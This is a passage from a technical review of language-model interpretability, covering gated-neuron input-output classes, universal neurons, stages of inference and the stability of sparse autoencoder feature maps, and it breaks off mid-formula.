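Other neurons act on attention heads. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to do. Many heads then attend to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker placed before the text. In GPT-2 medium, the median head copies 19.4 times less from this token than from the average token.

A neuron can therefore turn a head down by making it attend to the BOS token. Suppose a head gives this token a weight of 0.2 and shares the other 0.8 among words in the text. If a neuron raises the BOS weight to 0.9, only 0.1 remains for the words, and their contribution falls to an eighth of what it was. To find candidates, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

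$$h=w_{out}^{\top}W_Q^{\top}k_{BOS}$$

where $W_Q$ converts the residual stream into the head's query (what it looks for) and $k_{BOS}$ is the BOS token's key (what the query is compared with). A positive score suggests that the neuron deactivates the head, and a negative one that it activates it.

They then tested the candidates by removing a neuron's contribution from the input of one head and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Without neuron 4.3594, head 5.0 attended less to the BOS token and its output became larger. This supports the explanation for that pair, but such neurons may be rare. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found 21 neurons that deactivate a head, most of which already had another role, and none that activate one.

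### When the labels disagree

The families and the roles can describe the same neuron in conflicting ways. For example, the suppression neurons for years tend to be active just before a year, so they could get the same activation-based label as the prediction neurons for years.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons become active when a year is plausible but uncertain. On this view, several neurons separately estimate whether a year comes next, and together they are more accurate than any one alone. This would explain why a neuron appears to work against the correct answer, but they did not test this idea.

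Neurons can also have similar effects but different triggers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a group of "consensus" neurons, including one that is active on words such as "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause and another on lists and ordinal numbers. Their output weights point in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 to 0.73 between pairs in the main group. An "exception" neuron has a similarity of 0.838 to the group's average but is active in different contexts. Classifying these neurons by output weights alone would miss their main difference, which is when they are active.

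Output weights also stay the same whatever the input, even in looped models, which run the same layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that a neuron's label as a prediction or suppression neuron therefore can't change between passes, even if the layer's function does. In most of the looped models it covers, these neurons tend to be in the final layers, which run only once.

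### Near-duplicates and ablation

Universal neurons often have near-duplicates in the same model. For example, GPT-2 medium has 105 neurons that respond to the BOS token and several neurons for some common words. This seems wasteful, since one neuron with larger output weights could have the same effect.

Gurnee and colleagues found very few neurons with almost identical weights. The apparent duplicates may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones. They may also be separate estimates of the same feature, which are more accurate when averaged. If four neurons have independent errors of equal size, their average has half the error of each.

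When several neurons support the same feature, ablating one can make the feature look unimportant. If four neurons each add 1 point to a token's score, removing one lowers the total only from 4 to 3, and the model's answer may not change.

Removing many neurons at once is one way round this. When Nandan and colleagues set all the universal neurons in GPT-2 small to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially, and the universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. They also report that removing all the other neurons had very little effect. That would mean the model barely uses about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe, so this comparison needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

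A more selective approach is to search for small groups of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes thousands of groups in Llama-3.1-8B, with functions such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. A group of at most 128 neurons in some layer passed tests for being both necessary and sufficient for the model's behaviour on only 10.3% of new prompts. Small groups therefore explain some behaviour that single neurons might not.

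### Shared neurons in larger models

Gurnee and colleagues compared only small models of the same design, partly because different model families split text into different tokens. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues solved this problem by comparing activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. They studied language models of up to about 30 billion parameters and counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match. This rule has no minimum correlation, so the counts can't be compared with those from the 0.5 cutoff.

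The number of shared neurons grew roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where N is the total number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by about 60%. This supports the earlier suspicion that universal neurons make up a smaller fraction of larger models. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

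Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. They assume that the r-th most important feature has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with β greater than 1. The best use of the neurons is then to represent the most important features cleanly and leave the rest in superposition. The number of clean features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so an α of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7. Different networks would represent the same important features cleanly but mix the others differently, which would make the neurons that mix them hard to match.

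If this explanation is right, shared neurons should also become more specific in larger models. In Pythia, the average kurtosis of their effects on the vocabulary increased with model size, while that of the other neurons stayed near zero. One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B identified JavaScript in a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09. This is a single chosen example, but *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports a similar pattern across whole models. Neurons that were easier to interpret tended to have closer matches in other models, though this relationship was weaker in GPT-2 and two other small language models than in vision models.

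## Input-output classes of gated neurons

Gerstner and Schütze use only a neuron's weights to classify it by how the direction it detects relates to what it writes to the residual stream. A neuron might add more of the direction it detects, remove some of it or write something else entirely. Neither a neuron's activations, which show what triggers it, nor its output weights, which show what it adds, reveal this relationship on their own. They studied gated neurons, which Llama, Gemma, OLMo and many other recent models use instead of the simpler neurons in GPT-2.

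### Three weight vectors

A neuron in GPT-2 has one vector of incoming weights and one of outgoing weights. A gated neuron has two incoming vectors, the gate and the linear input. If x is the residual stream after normalisation, the neuron adds

$$\text{Swish}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x)\,w_{out},\qquad \text{Swish}(t)=\frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

to the stream. The number that multiplies $w_{out}$ is the neuron's activation. Swish(t) is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to 0 when t is large and negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at its lowest. The gate is open when $w_{gate}\cdot x$ is positive and closed otherwise.

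Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and a neuron has the gate (1, 0), the linear input (0, 1) and the output (0.8, 0.6). The gate reads the first coordinate and the linear input reads the second:

| Stream x | Swish of the gate reading | Input reading | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.76 | 1 | 1.76 | (1.41, 1.06) |
| (2, −1) | 1.76 | −1 | −1.76 | (−1.41, −1.06) |
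| (−1, 1) | −0.27 | 1 | −0.27 | (−0.22, −0.16) |
| (−1, −1) | −0.27 | −1 | 0.27 | (0.22, 0.16) |

When the gate is open, the neuron adds its output vector if the input reading is positive and subtracts it if the reading is negative. When the gate is slightly closed, it does the reverse, but more weakly. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, treats the four combinations of gate and input signs separately because a neuron's function can differ between them.

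### The six classes

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Gerstner and Schütze count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. This gives six classes:

| Class | Input and output | Gate and output | Effect while the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same direction | aligned | adds more of what it detects |
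| Conditional enrichment | same direction | not aligned | strengthens one direction if another is present |
| Depletion | opposite | aligned | removes some of what it detects |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | not aligned | weakens one direction if another is present |
| Proportional change | not aligned | aligned | raises or lowers the gate's direction in proportion to the input reading |
| Orthogonal output | not aligned | not aligned | writes a direction that it doesn't read |

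For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might read and write the direction for the next word being "review", with a gate that opens only when a verb is likely. The neuron then makes "review" even more likely if the residual stream already points towards it, and even less likely if the stream points away from it.

The sign of the cosine between gate and output doesn't affect a neuron's class, because reversing both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ flips that sign but leaves the neuron's effect unchanged (the two minus signs cancel). The cosine between gate and input doesn't affect the class either, but Gerstner and Schütze add the word "atypical" if it doesn't fit the pattern expected from the other two cosines. In a typical enrichment neuron, for instance, all three vectors lie roughly along one line.

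This classification doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, because reordering a layer moves each neuron's three vectors together. The cosines also don't depend on the vectors' lengths, so making $w_{in}$ ten times longer and $w_{out}$ ten times shorter doesn't change them.

A neuron's class depends on the cosine threshold above which two weight vectors count as aligned, although the choice of threshold doesn't affect the neuron's behaviour. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine is 0.8 between gate and output, 0.6 between input and output, and 0 between gate and input. At a threshold of 0.5, the neuron is classed as an atypical enrichment neuron. At 0.7, the input no longer counts as aligned with the output, so the neuron is classed as a proportional change neuron. At 0.9, the gate no longer counts as aligned with the output either, so it is classed as an orthogonal output neuron.

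### Results in twelve models

Gerstner and Schütze classified every MLP neuron in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of the neurons write to a direction they also read, and the share rises to about half in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons are rare and mostly appear in the last few layers.

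In all 12 models, the median cosine between input and output is broadly positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end, though some models deviate in the details. In the first layer of Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The next layers have almost none, but these neurons make up about a quarter of each layer from 11 to 17. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion neurons reach 17% in layer 9 of 16.

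The counts for OLMo-7B show how uneven the classes are:

| Class | Neurons | Share of all neurons | Of these, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% | – |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% | 674 |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% | 128 |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% | 44 |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% | 604 |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% | 236 |

Most enrichment and depletion neurons are atypical, so only 267 of 352,256 neurons read and write along a single line.

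These classes cover every neuron, whereas the roles based on output weights left more than 99% of this model's neurons unclassified. Neurons with the same role can also belong to different input-output classes. Of the 1,319 prediction neurons, 826 have orthogonal output and only 21 are enrichment neurons. Both of the model's entropy neurons are conditional depletion neurons.

### Where the classes strain

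Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron by its cosines and found no cluster where both cosines are near zero, as one would expect if orthogonal output were a natural type. Many orthogonal output neurons belong to the edge of a large cluster centred on a positive cosine between input and output, which suggests that they also somewhat strengthen what they read.

The residual stream of OLMo-7B has 4,096 coordinates, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Under the threshold, a cosine of 0.4 counts as zero, although it is 25 times that size. The label "orthogonal output" therefore covers many neurons whose input and output are much more closely related than chance would explain.

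Cosines close to 1 or −1 also almost never occur, so hardly any neuron just copies or erases a direction. Gerstner and Schütze prefer the term "enrichment" to "increase" because they think enrichment neurons add something new but related, such as "Dublin" when the neuron detects "Ireland".

One of their examples shows that a very small difference in cosine can change a neuron's class. Neuron 29.10900 in OLMo-7B promotes "these" when the text is about the present, probably because of the phrase "these days". The cosine between its gate and output is −0.4992, so it counts as conditional depletion, but at −0.5001 it would have counted as depletion.

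A comparison with mismatched neurons would be a better test than a fixed threshold. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) made this comparison for models without gates by shuffling which input and output vectors belonged to which neuron. In all 999 shuffles, the layer's inputs and outputs were less strongly coupled, by their score, than in the trained network. When they shuffled the output vectors partway through training and then continued, each output adapted to its new input. Training therefore creates the relationship between a neuron's input and output, even though the boundaries between the six classes are arbitrary. According to Oh and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Gerstner and others also uses mismatched pairs, with two groups called strengthening and weakening neurons.

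### Double checking

The word "conditional" is often misleading, because it implies that the gate tests for something other than what the neuron writes. Two vectors at right angles can still detect the same concept. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the direction (1, 1) represents a city. The gate (1, 0) and the input (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with that direction, although their cosine with each other is 0.

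Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and suggest that it makes detection more precise. If the gate and the input were both (1, 0), any stream with a positive first coordinate would make the neuron strongly active, which is half of the plane. With the gate at (1, 0) and the input at (0, 1), both coordinates have to be positive, which leaves a quarter. (The activation is also slightly positive when both are negative, as the last row of the first table shows.)

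In OLMo-7B, the gate and input vectors of neuron 29.4180 are almost at right angles (cosine −0.03). Both respond to words like "here", and the neuron activates most strongly on "here or", where it predicts "there". Someone who looked only at the cosines would conclude that the neuron combines unrelated information.

These examples come from the last few layers, and Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be interpretable. But in all 12 models, most neurons have gate and input vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other, so the problem could affect a large share of the conditional classes.

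### Enrichment neurons that subtract

The class names describe what a neuron does when its gate is open, but most gates are closed most of the time. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found that 62% to 83% of gates in the middle layers of ten gated models were closed at a typical token. A closed gate still lets through a small negative value, so a neuron that strengthens a direction when its gate is open slightly weakens that direction when the gate is closed.

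The individual effects are small but numerous. Between 53% and 91% of the neurons in these layers are strengthening neurons, which here means that their output points at least slightly along their input. On average, an MLP layer removes 15% to 46% of a direction that an earlier layer wrote. This helps to explain why adjacent layers partly cancel each other, which other researchers had interpreted as each layer selectively removing poor contributions from the previous one. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found little sign of such selection, since a layer weakened what the previous layer had written at a different token at least as much as what that layer had written at the same token.

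They tested the explanation by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of Swish. The average cosine between the contributions of adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to 0.021, so the cancellation disappeared. In a copy trained on the same data with Swish unchanged, the average was −0.170. The altered model's loss was 0.165 higher than the copy's. Llama-3.2-1B behaved similarly, with a loss increase of 0.341. The experiment changed every neuron at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the enrichment neurons.

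Another possible reason for apparent self-repair is that a layer can subtract part of what the previous layer contributed. If a researcher removes that contribution, the subtraction also stops, which can look as if the later layer had compensated.

Negative values can matter for specific abilities too. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong et al. (2026) disabled them in a small set of neurons and found that this mainly harmed the handling of syntax. A control ablation that raised overall prediction error by the same amount did more damage on benchmarks unrelated to grammar. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, the follow-up by Gerstner and others found that weakening neurons also have a strong effect when their gates are negative.

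Gerstner and Schütze had already seen the reversal in neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B, whose weights fit the definition of a depletion neuron for "again". But when "again" is a plausible but weak prediction, as after "once", the gate is slightly negative and the neuron makes "again" more likely.

### The conflict with GPT-2

Neurons whose output opposes their input occur mostly in the early layers in GPT-2, but mostly in the later layers in gated models. Gerstner and Schütze concluded that findings from older models may not apply to newer ones.

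Oh and colleagues trained models without gates and found neurons that oppose their input throughout the network, not only in the early layers. In the largest models (405 million parameters), 83% of the neurons write against the direction they read, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons in each layer with the strongest coupling, the share is 98.5%, and the opposition is strongest in the middle layers.

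The difference in weights between models with and without gates may partly conceal a similarity in function. Suppose an ungated ReLU neuron has output weights exactly opposite to its input weights (a cosine of −1). If its input reading rises from 1 to 2, its contribution along the input direction goes from −1 to −2, which counteracts the increase. A gated neuron whose output weights equal its input weights (a cosine of 1) also counteracts this increase when its gate reading is −1, because its contribution goes from −0.27 to −0.54.

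Dam and Gopalakrishnan found this difference in real models. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, which have no gates, active neurons with opposed weights weaken what the layer reads, while in gated models, most of the weakening comes from neurons with aligned weights and closed gates. But the match is only approximate. The median cosine is −0.36 in Pythia-160M and about −0.10 in GPT-2, and OPT-1.3B, which also has no gates, shows no such weakening on average. Layer averages also don't show that any particular neuron in GPT-2 has a counterpart in Llama.

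Researchers can't apply a class defined by the sign of a cosine to another architecture without checking what the neurons do there. "Depletion" would describe many early neurons in GPT-2 fairly well, but the early gated neurons with a similar average effect would mostly be classed as "enrichment".

### Depth and the stages of inference

The results by layer depend on the order of the layers, which is meaningful, unlike the order of neurons within a layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how much layer order matters by deleting single layers or swapping adjacent ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, while the middle layers tolerated both deletion and swapping. Swapping did less harm than deletion, so the exact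 order of the middle layers seems to matter less than their presence.

From this and other evidence, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference:

| Stage | Usual depth | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first layers | joins pieces of words and names | attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | early to middle | works out meaning in context | word senses are easiest to read from the stream |
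| Prediction ensembling | from about the midpoint | turns features into predictions | prediction neurons become common |
| Residual sharpening | last layers | removes what is no longer useful | suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

For the second stage, they trained simple classifiers on the residual stream to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers. They also applied the unembedding to the stream after each layer, which gives a rough version of the model's prediction at that point. These predictions stayed uncertain until about the middle of the network, so the model seems to represent a word's meaning before using it to choose the next token.

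The evidence for sharpening is less specific. Running a block of layers from the second half of the model twice made predictions more confident, but that would also happen if the repeated layers promoted likely tokens instead of removing unhelpful features. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

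Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons carry out feature engineering and depletion neurons carry out residual sharpening. They base this on where the neurons occur and leave ablation tests to future work. The idea fits the depths at which the two classes occur in most gated models, but not the concentration of conditional enrichment neurons in the first layer of Yi-6B.

GPT-2 is a bigger problem because Lad and colleagues found signs of the same stages there, even though its depletion-like neurons are mostly in the early layers. If the stages are real, different architectures must carry them out with different classes of neuron, and a neuron's class can't be used to infer its stage.

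## Maps of sparse autoencoder features

The input-output classes are based on comparing the vectors of a single neuron. Comparing the directions of different units gives something closer to a map, and researchers have made such maps from sparse autoencoder features.

### How an SAE turns activations into features

An SAE has an encoder, which works out how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which adds the features back together:

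$$f=\sigma(W_{enc}x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}f+b_{dec}$$

Here x is an activation vector from the original model, $f_i$ is the strength of feature i, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets most strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, usually scaled to length 1. Training leaves the original model alone and adjusts the SAE to reduce

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

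The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. TopK SAEs, a common variant, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates. An SAE with many features can assign separate ones to the unrelated things that activate a single polysemantic neuron. Researchers use SAE features as units instead of neurons mainly because the features tend to be active in more consistent contexts.

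Like neurons, the features have no meaningful order, but the angle between any two feature directions doesn't depend on the order of the features. Rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change the angle either, because all the directions rotate together.

### Parallelograms

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for structure at three scales in the feature directions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms and trapezoids. If a single direction turned male words into female ones, the step from "man" to "woman" would equal the step from "king" to "queen", and the four points would form a parallelogram. In a trapezoid, the two steps point the same way but differ in length, as might happen with Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern.

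To find these shapes, they calculated the difference between every pair of vectors and clustered the differences. With SAE features, this produced mostly noise. They then tried the model's own activations for pairs of words with known relations, and found that the largest source of variation in the first layer was word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, which distorts the trapezoid. Removing such distractions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA) made the shapes much clearer.

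The evidence for parallelograms among SAE features is weak, since the clear examples come from activations. LDA also uses the known relations to find directions that separate them, so it would tighten the clusters somewhat even if the relations had little effect on the geometry.

### Lobes

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether features that are active in the same documents also have similar directions. They called groups of co-occurring features "lobes", by analogy with the brain, but described such analogies as playful and imprecise.

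They used an SAE for layer 12 with about 16,000 features, of which 41 are active on an average token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, took up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each, and counted two features as co-occurring if both had a strength above 1 somewhere in the same block. They then calculated the phi coefficient for each pair:

$$\phi=\frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

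Here $m_{11}$ is the number of blocks with both features, $m_{00}$ the number with neither, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers with only one.

Suppose there are 1,000 documents of one block each. Feature A occurs in 100, feature B in 80, and both in 60. Then 40 documents have only A, 20 have only B and 880 have neither, so

$$\phi=\frac{60\times 880-40\times 20}{\sqrt{100\times 900\times 80\times 920}}=\frac{52{,}000}{81{,}388}\approx 0.64$$

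If A and B were unrelated, they would occur together in about 8 documents and φ would be 0. Li and colleagues also tried four other measures, which give the following values for these two cases:

| Measure | Both in 60 documents | Both in 8 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Phi coefficient | 0.64 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Dice coefficient | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.75 | 0.10 |
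| Simple matching | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Simple matching is high even for unrelated features because it counts the many documents in which neither feature occurs. Of the five measures, phi gave the best match between co-occurrence and geometry, but a lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five.

Li and colleagues formed the lobes using spectral clustering, the method that Filan and colleagues applied to graphs of weights. With two clusters, one lobe was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split mainly into a lobe for short messages and dialogue and a lobe for scientific papers. The researchers chose the number of clusters, so these results don't show that the model has two or three natural divisions.

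The null hypothesis was that co-occurring features are scattered uniformly through the activation space. To test it, the researchers clustered the features again by the cosines between their directions and measured how well these clusters matched the lobes. The match was 954 standard deviations better than with shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On held-out features, it beat classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

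These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the two groupings agree. In 16,000 coin tosses, 52% heads would be five standard deviations above the expected result, even though such a coin is almost fair. A uniform scatter is also an easy hypothesis to reject, because if an SAE represents programming with many similar features, they will point in similar directions and occur in the same documents even if there is no larger organisation.

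A lobe is therefore a region only in the sense that its features have relatively similar directions. It isn't a separate part of the network, because all the features share one residual stream.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how widely the feature directions spread along different axes. In layer 12, the variance along the k-th widest axis fell roughly as $k^{-0.47}$, which would give the 100th axis about 11% of the variance of the widest. The decline was gentler in the first and last layers they report, where the 100th axis would have about a third of the widest axis's variance. Variance declined much less steeply for the model's activations than for the SAE features, so the SAE may cause part of the decline.

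### What a flat picture can show

Li and colleagues illustrated the lobes with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane. It gives each pair of points a score that is high if they are close neighbours, then moves the points around the plane until their scores there match the original scores as closely as possible. UMAP, another popular method, links each point to its nearest neighbours and draws the resulting network.

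Both methods are designed to keep close neighbours together, at the expense of longer distances. Some distortion is unavoidable. Four points in three dimensions can all be equally far apart, but on a plane the longest distance between four points is always at least 41% greater than the shortest. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so it has room for 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, which no flat drawing can show as equally distant.

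The gap between two groups in a t-SNE map is a poor measure of how different they are. Group size is also unreliable, because t-SNE adjusts its scale to the local density and can draw tight and loose groups equally large. Changing the number of neighbours used for each point can merge or split groups, and some settings produce clumps even from random data.

The two statistical tests of the lobes use the full directions, so they don't depend on any of this. But the impression that a lobe has a sharp border, or lies next to one lobe and far from another, comes only from the picture. Bricken, Templeton and others had earlier noticed "neighbourhoods" of related features in UMAP plots, and Li and colleagues designed their tests to quantify such observations.

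### Different seeds, different features

The geometry is only as reliable as the features themselves. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the random starting weights differed.

To compare features across sparse autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. Only 42% of the features were shared.

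In a comparison of nine SAEs, on average about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Overlap fell as the number of features grew and rose with longer training. Some unmatched features still had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss features that a researcher would want to know about.

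Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if a similar one appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE with 16,384 features:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance reproduced | Stable | Unstable |
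|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In these examples, the SAE types that reproduce the activations more accurately are less stable. Longer training makes TopK SAEs more stable, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

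The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them did less damage to the model's predictions. Their individual directions changed between runs, but together they occupied much the same subspace each time, so they aren't simply noise.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial 32-dimensional data, which they built from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a given feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Many sets of 20 directions fit the data in the plane equally well, and each run found a different set. The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found very few stable features, so the stable features of a trained model do seem to reflect something it has learned.

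The broad regions of a feature map are therefore probably more reliable than its individual points. It is still unclear whether the lobes would appear again with a different seed. Li and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed, so comparing SAEs within the collection can't answer the question.

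*Aligned Training* (2026) argues that shared starting weights explain the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, an earlier attempt to make features consistent across random seeds. The paper attributes part of the instability across seeds to the encoder and decoder being free to vary independently, and describes a training method that makes SAEs trained from different seeds learn more similar features.

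### Splitting and absorption

The number of features also changes the map. In a small SAE, one feature might respond to all punctuation, while a larger SAE might have separate features for full stops, commas and question marks. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs learn new features by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. In GPT-2, features whose cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstructions, so they contained new information. Features with higher similarity tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that only about a third of the features are new when the number of features doubles.

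Large SAEs also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a larger SAE may learn nine, one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, describing a blue square with both features requires a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" feature, halfway between them, requires only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so the activity penalty favours it.

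Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine simpler ones, by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose and recommend trying several. A dense group of points on a map may therefore mean only that the SAE split one concept into many features.

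Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A separate "short" feature is active instead, and its direction contains a "starts with S" component. This component is about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature is about five times as strong on that token, so the total contribution is similar. When Chanin and colleagues removed this component, ablating the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

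The activity penalty explains this too. In one of their artificial examples, a general feature is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. An SAE that represents them separately uses an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 features per input. If the specific feature absorbs the general one, the general feature is active on only the other 20% of inputs, and the average falls to 0.25 with no loss of accuracy.

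Absorption distorts both the feature directions and the co-activation counts used to draw maps. The features for "short" and "starts with S" end up with more similar directions, yet they are never active on the same token, even though every occurrence of "short" starts with S. Counting co-activation over blocks of 256 tokens reduces the second distortion, because another word starting with S will usually be nearby.

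Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives average rates of up to about 0.35 but notes that the tests cover only the first letters of words. The true rate on this task may be higher, because the test does not count cases in which several features share the absorbed information.

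### Continuous concepts in pieces

Some concepts don't have separate parts. Days of the week form a cycle and temperatures form a scale, and a model can represent either as a curve in activation space. Researchers call a curve or surface like this a manifold. For example, Fel and colleagues found a circle of curve orientations in InceptionV1.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways an SAE might represent a manifold. It could use a small, fixed set of features whose strengths vary smoothly along the manifold ("capture"), or a separate feature for each part of the manifold ("shattering"). Between these is "dilution", where many partly redundant features overlap.

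Five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B mostly showed dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took many more features than the manifold had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some features that responded to the last digit, and so were active every tenth year, and others that indicated the decade. No single feature represented the year as a whole.

This makes it hard to find the pieces of a concept on a map. Two features that cover different stretches of a curve may not have similar directions, and features that jointly capture a manifold can be at right angles. Co-occurrence can also be misleading. Suppose seven features each respond to a different day of the week, and the days are equally common. Among tokens that name a day, no two of these features are active together, so φ is −1/6 for every pair. Clustering by φ on those tokens would tend to separate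 the features.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each pair of features a coupling that is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after accounting for all other features. A strong coupling of either sign can indicate that two features belong to the same manifold. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, these couplings and a simpler measure of co-activation correctly grouped the features, while the cosines between the features' directions did not.

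The test was small, with only three features per concept. Its result is compatible with the lobes, because Li and colleagues compared broad topics, while Bhalla and colleagues compared the parts of single concepts. Angles may be enough to separate code from conversation, but not to show which features together represent the day of the week.

### When similar directions interact

Similar directions also need not mean that two features affect each other. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between features i and j as

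$$I_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

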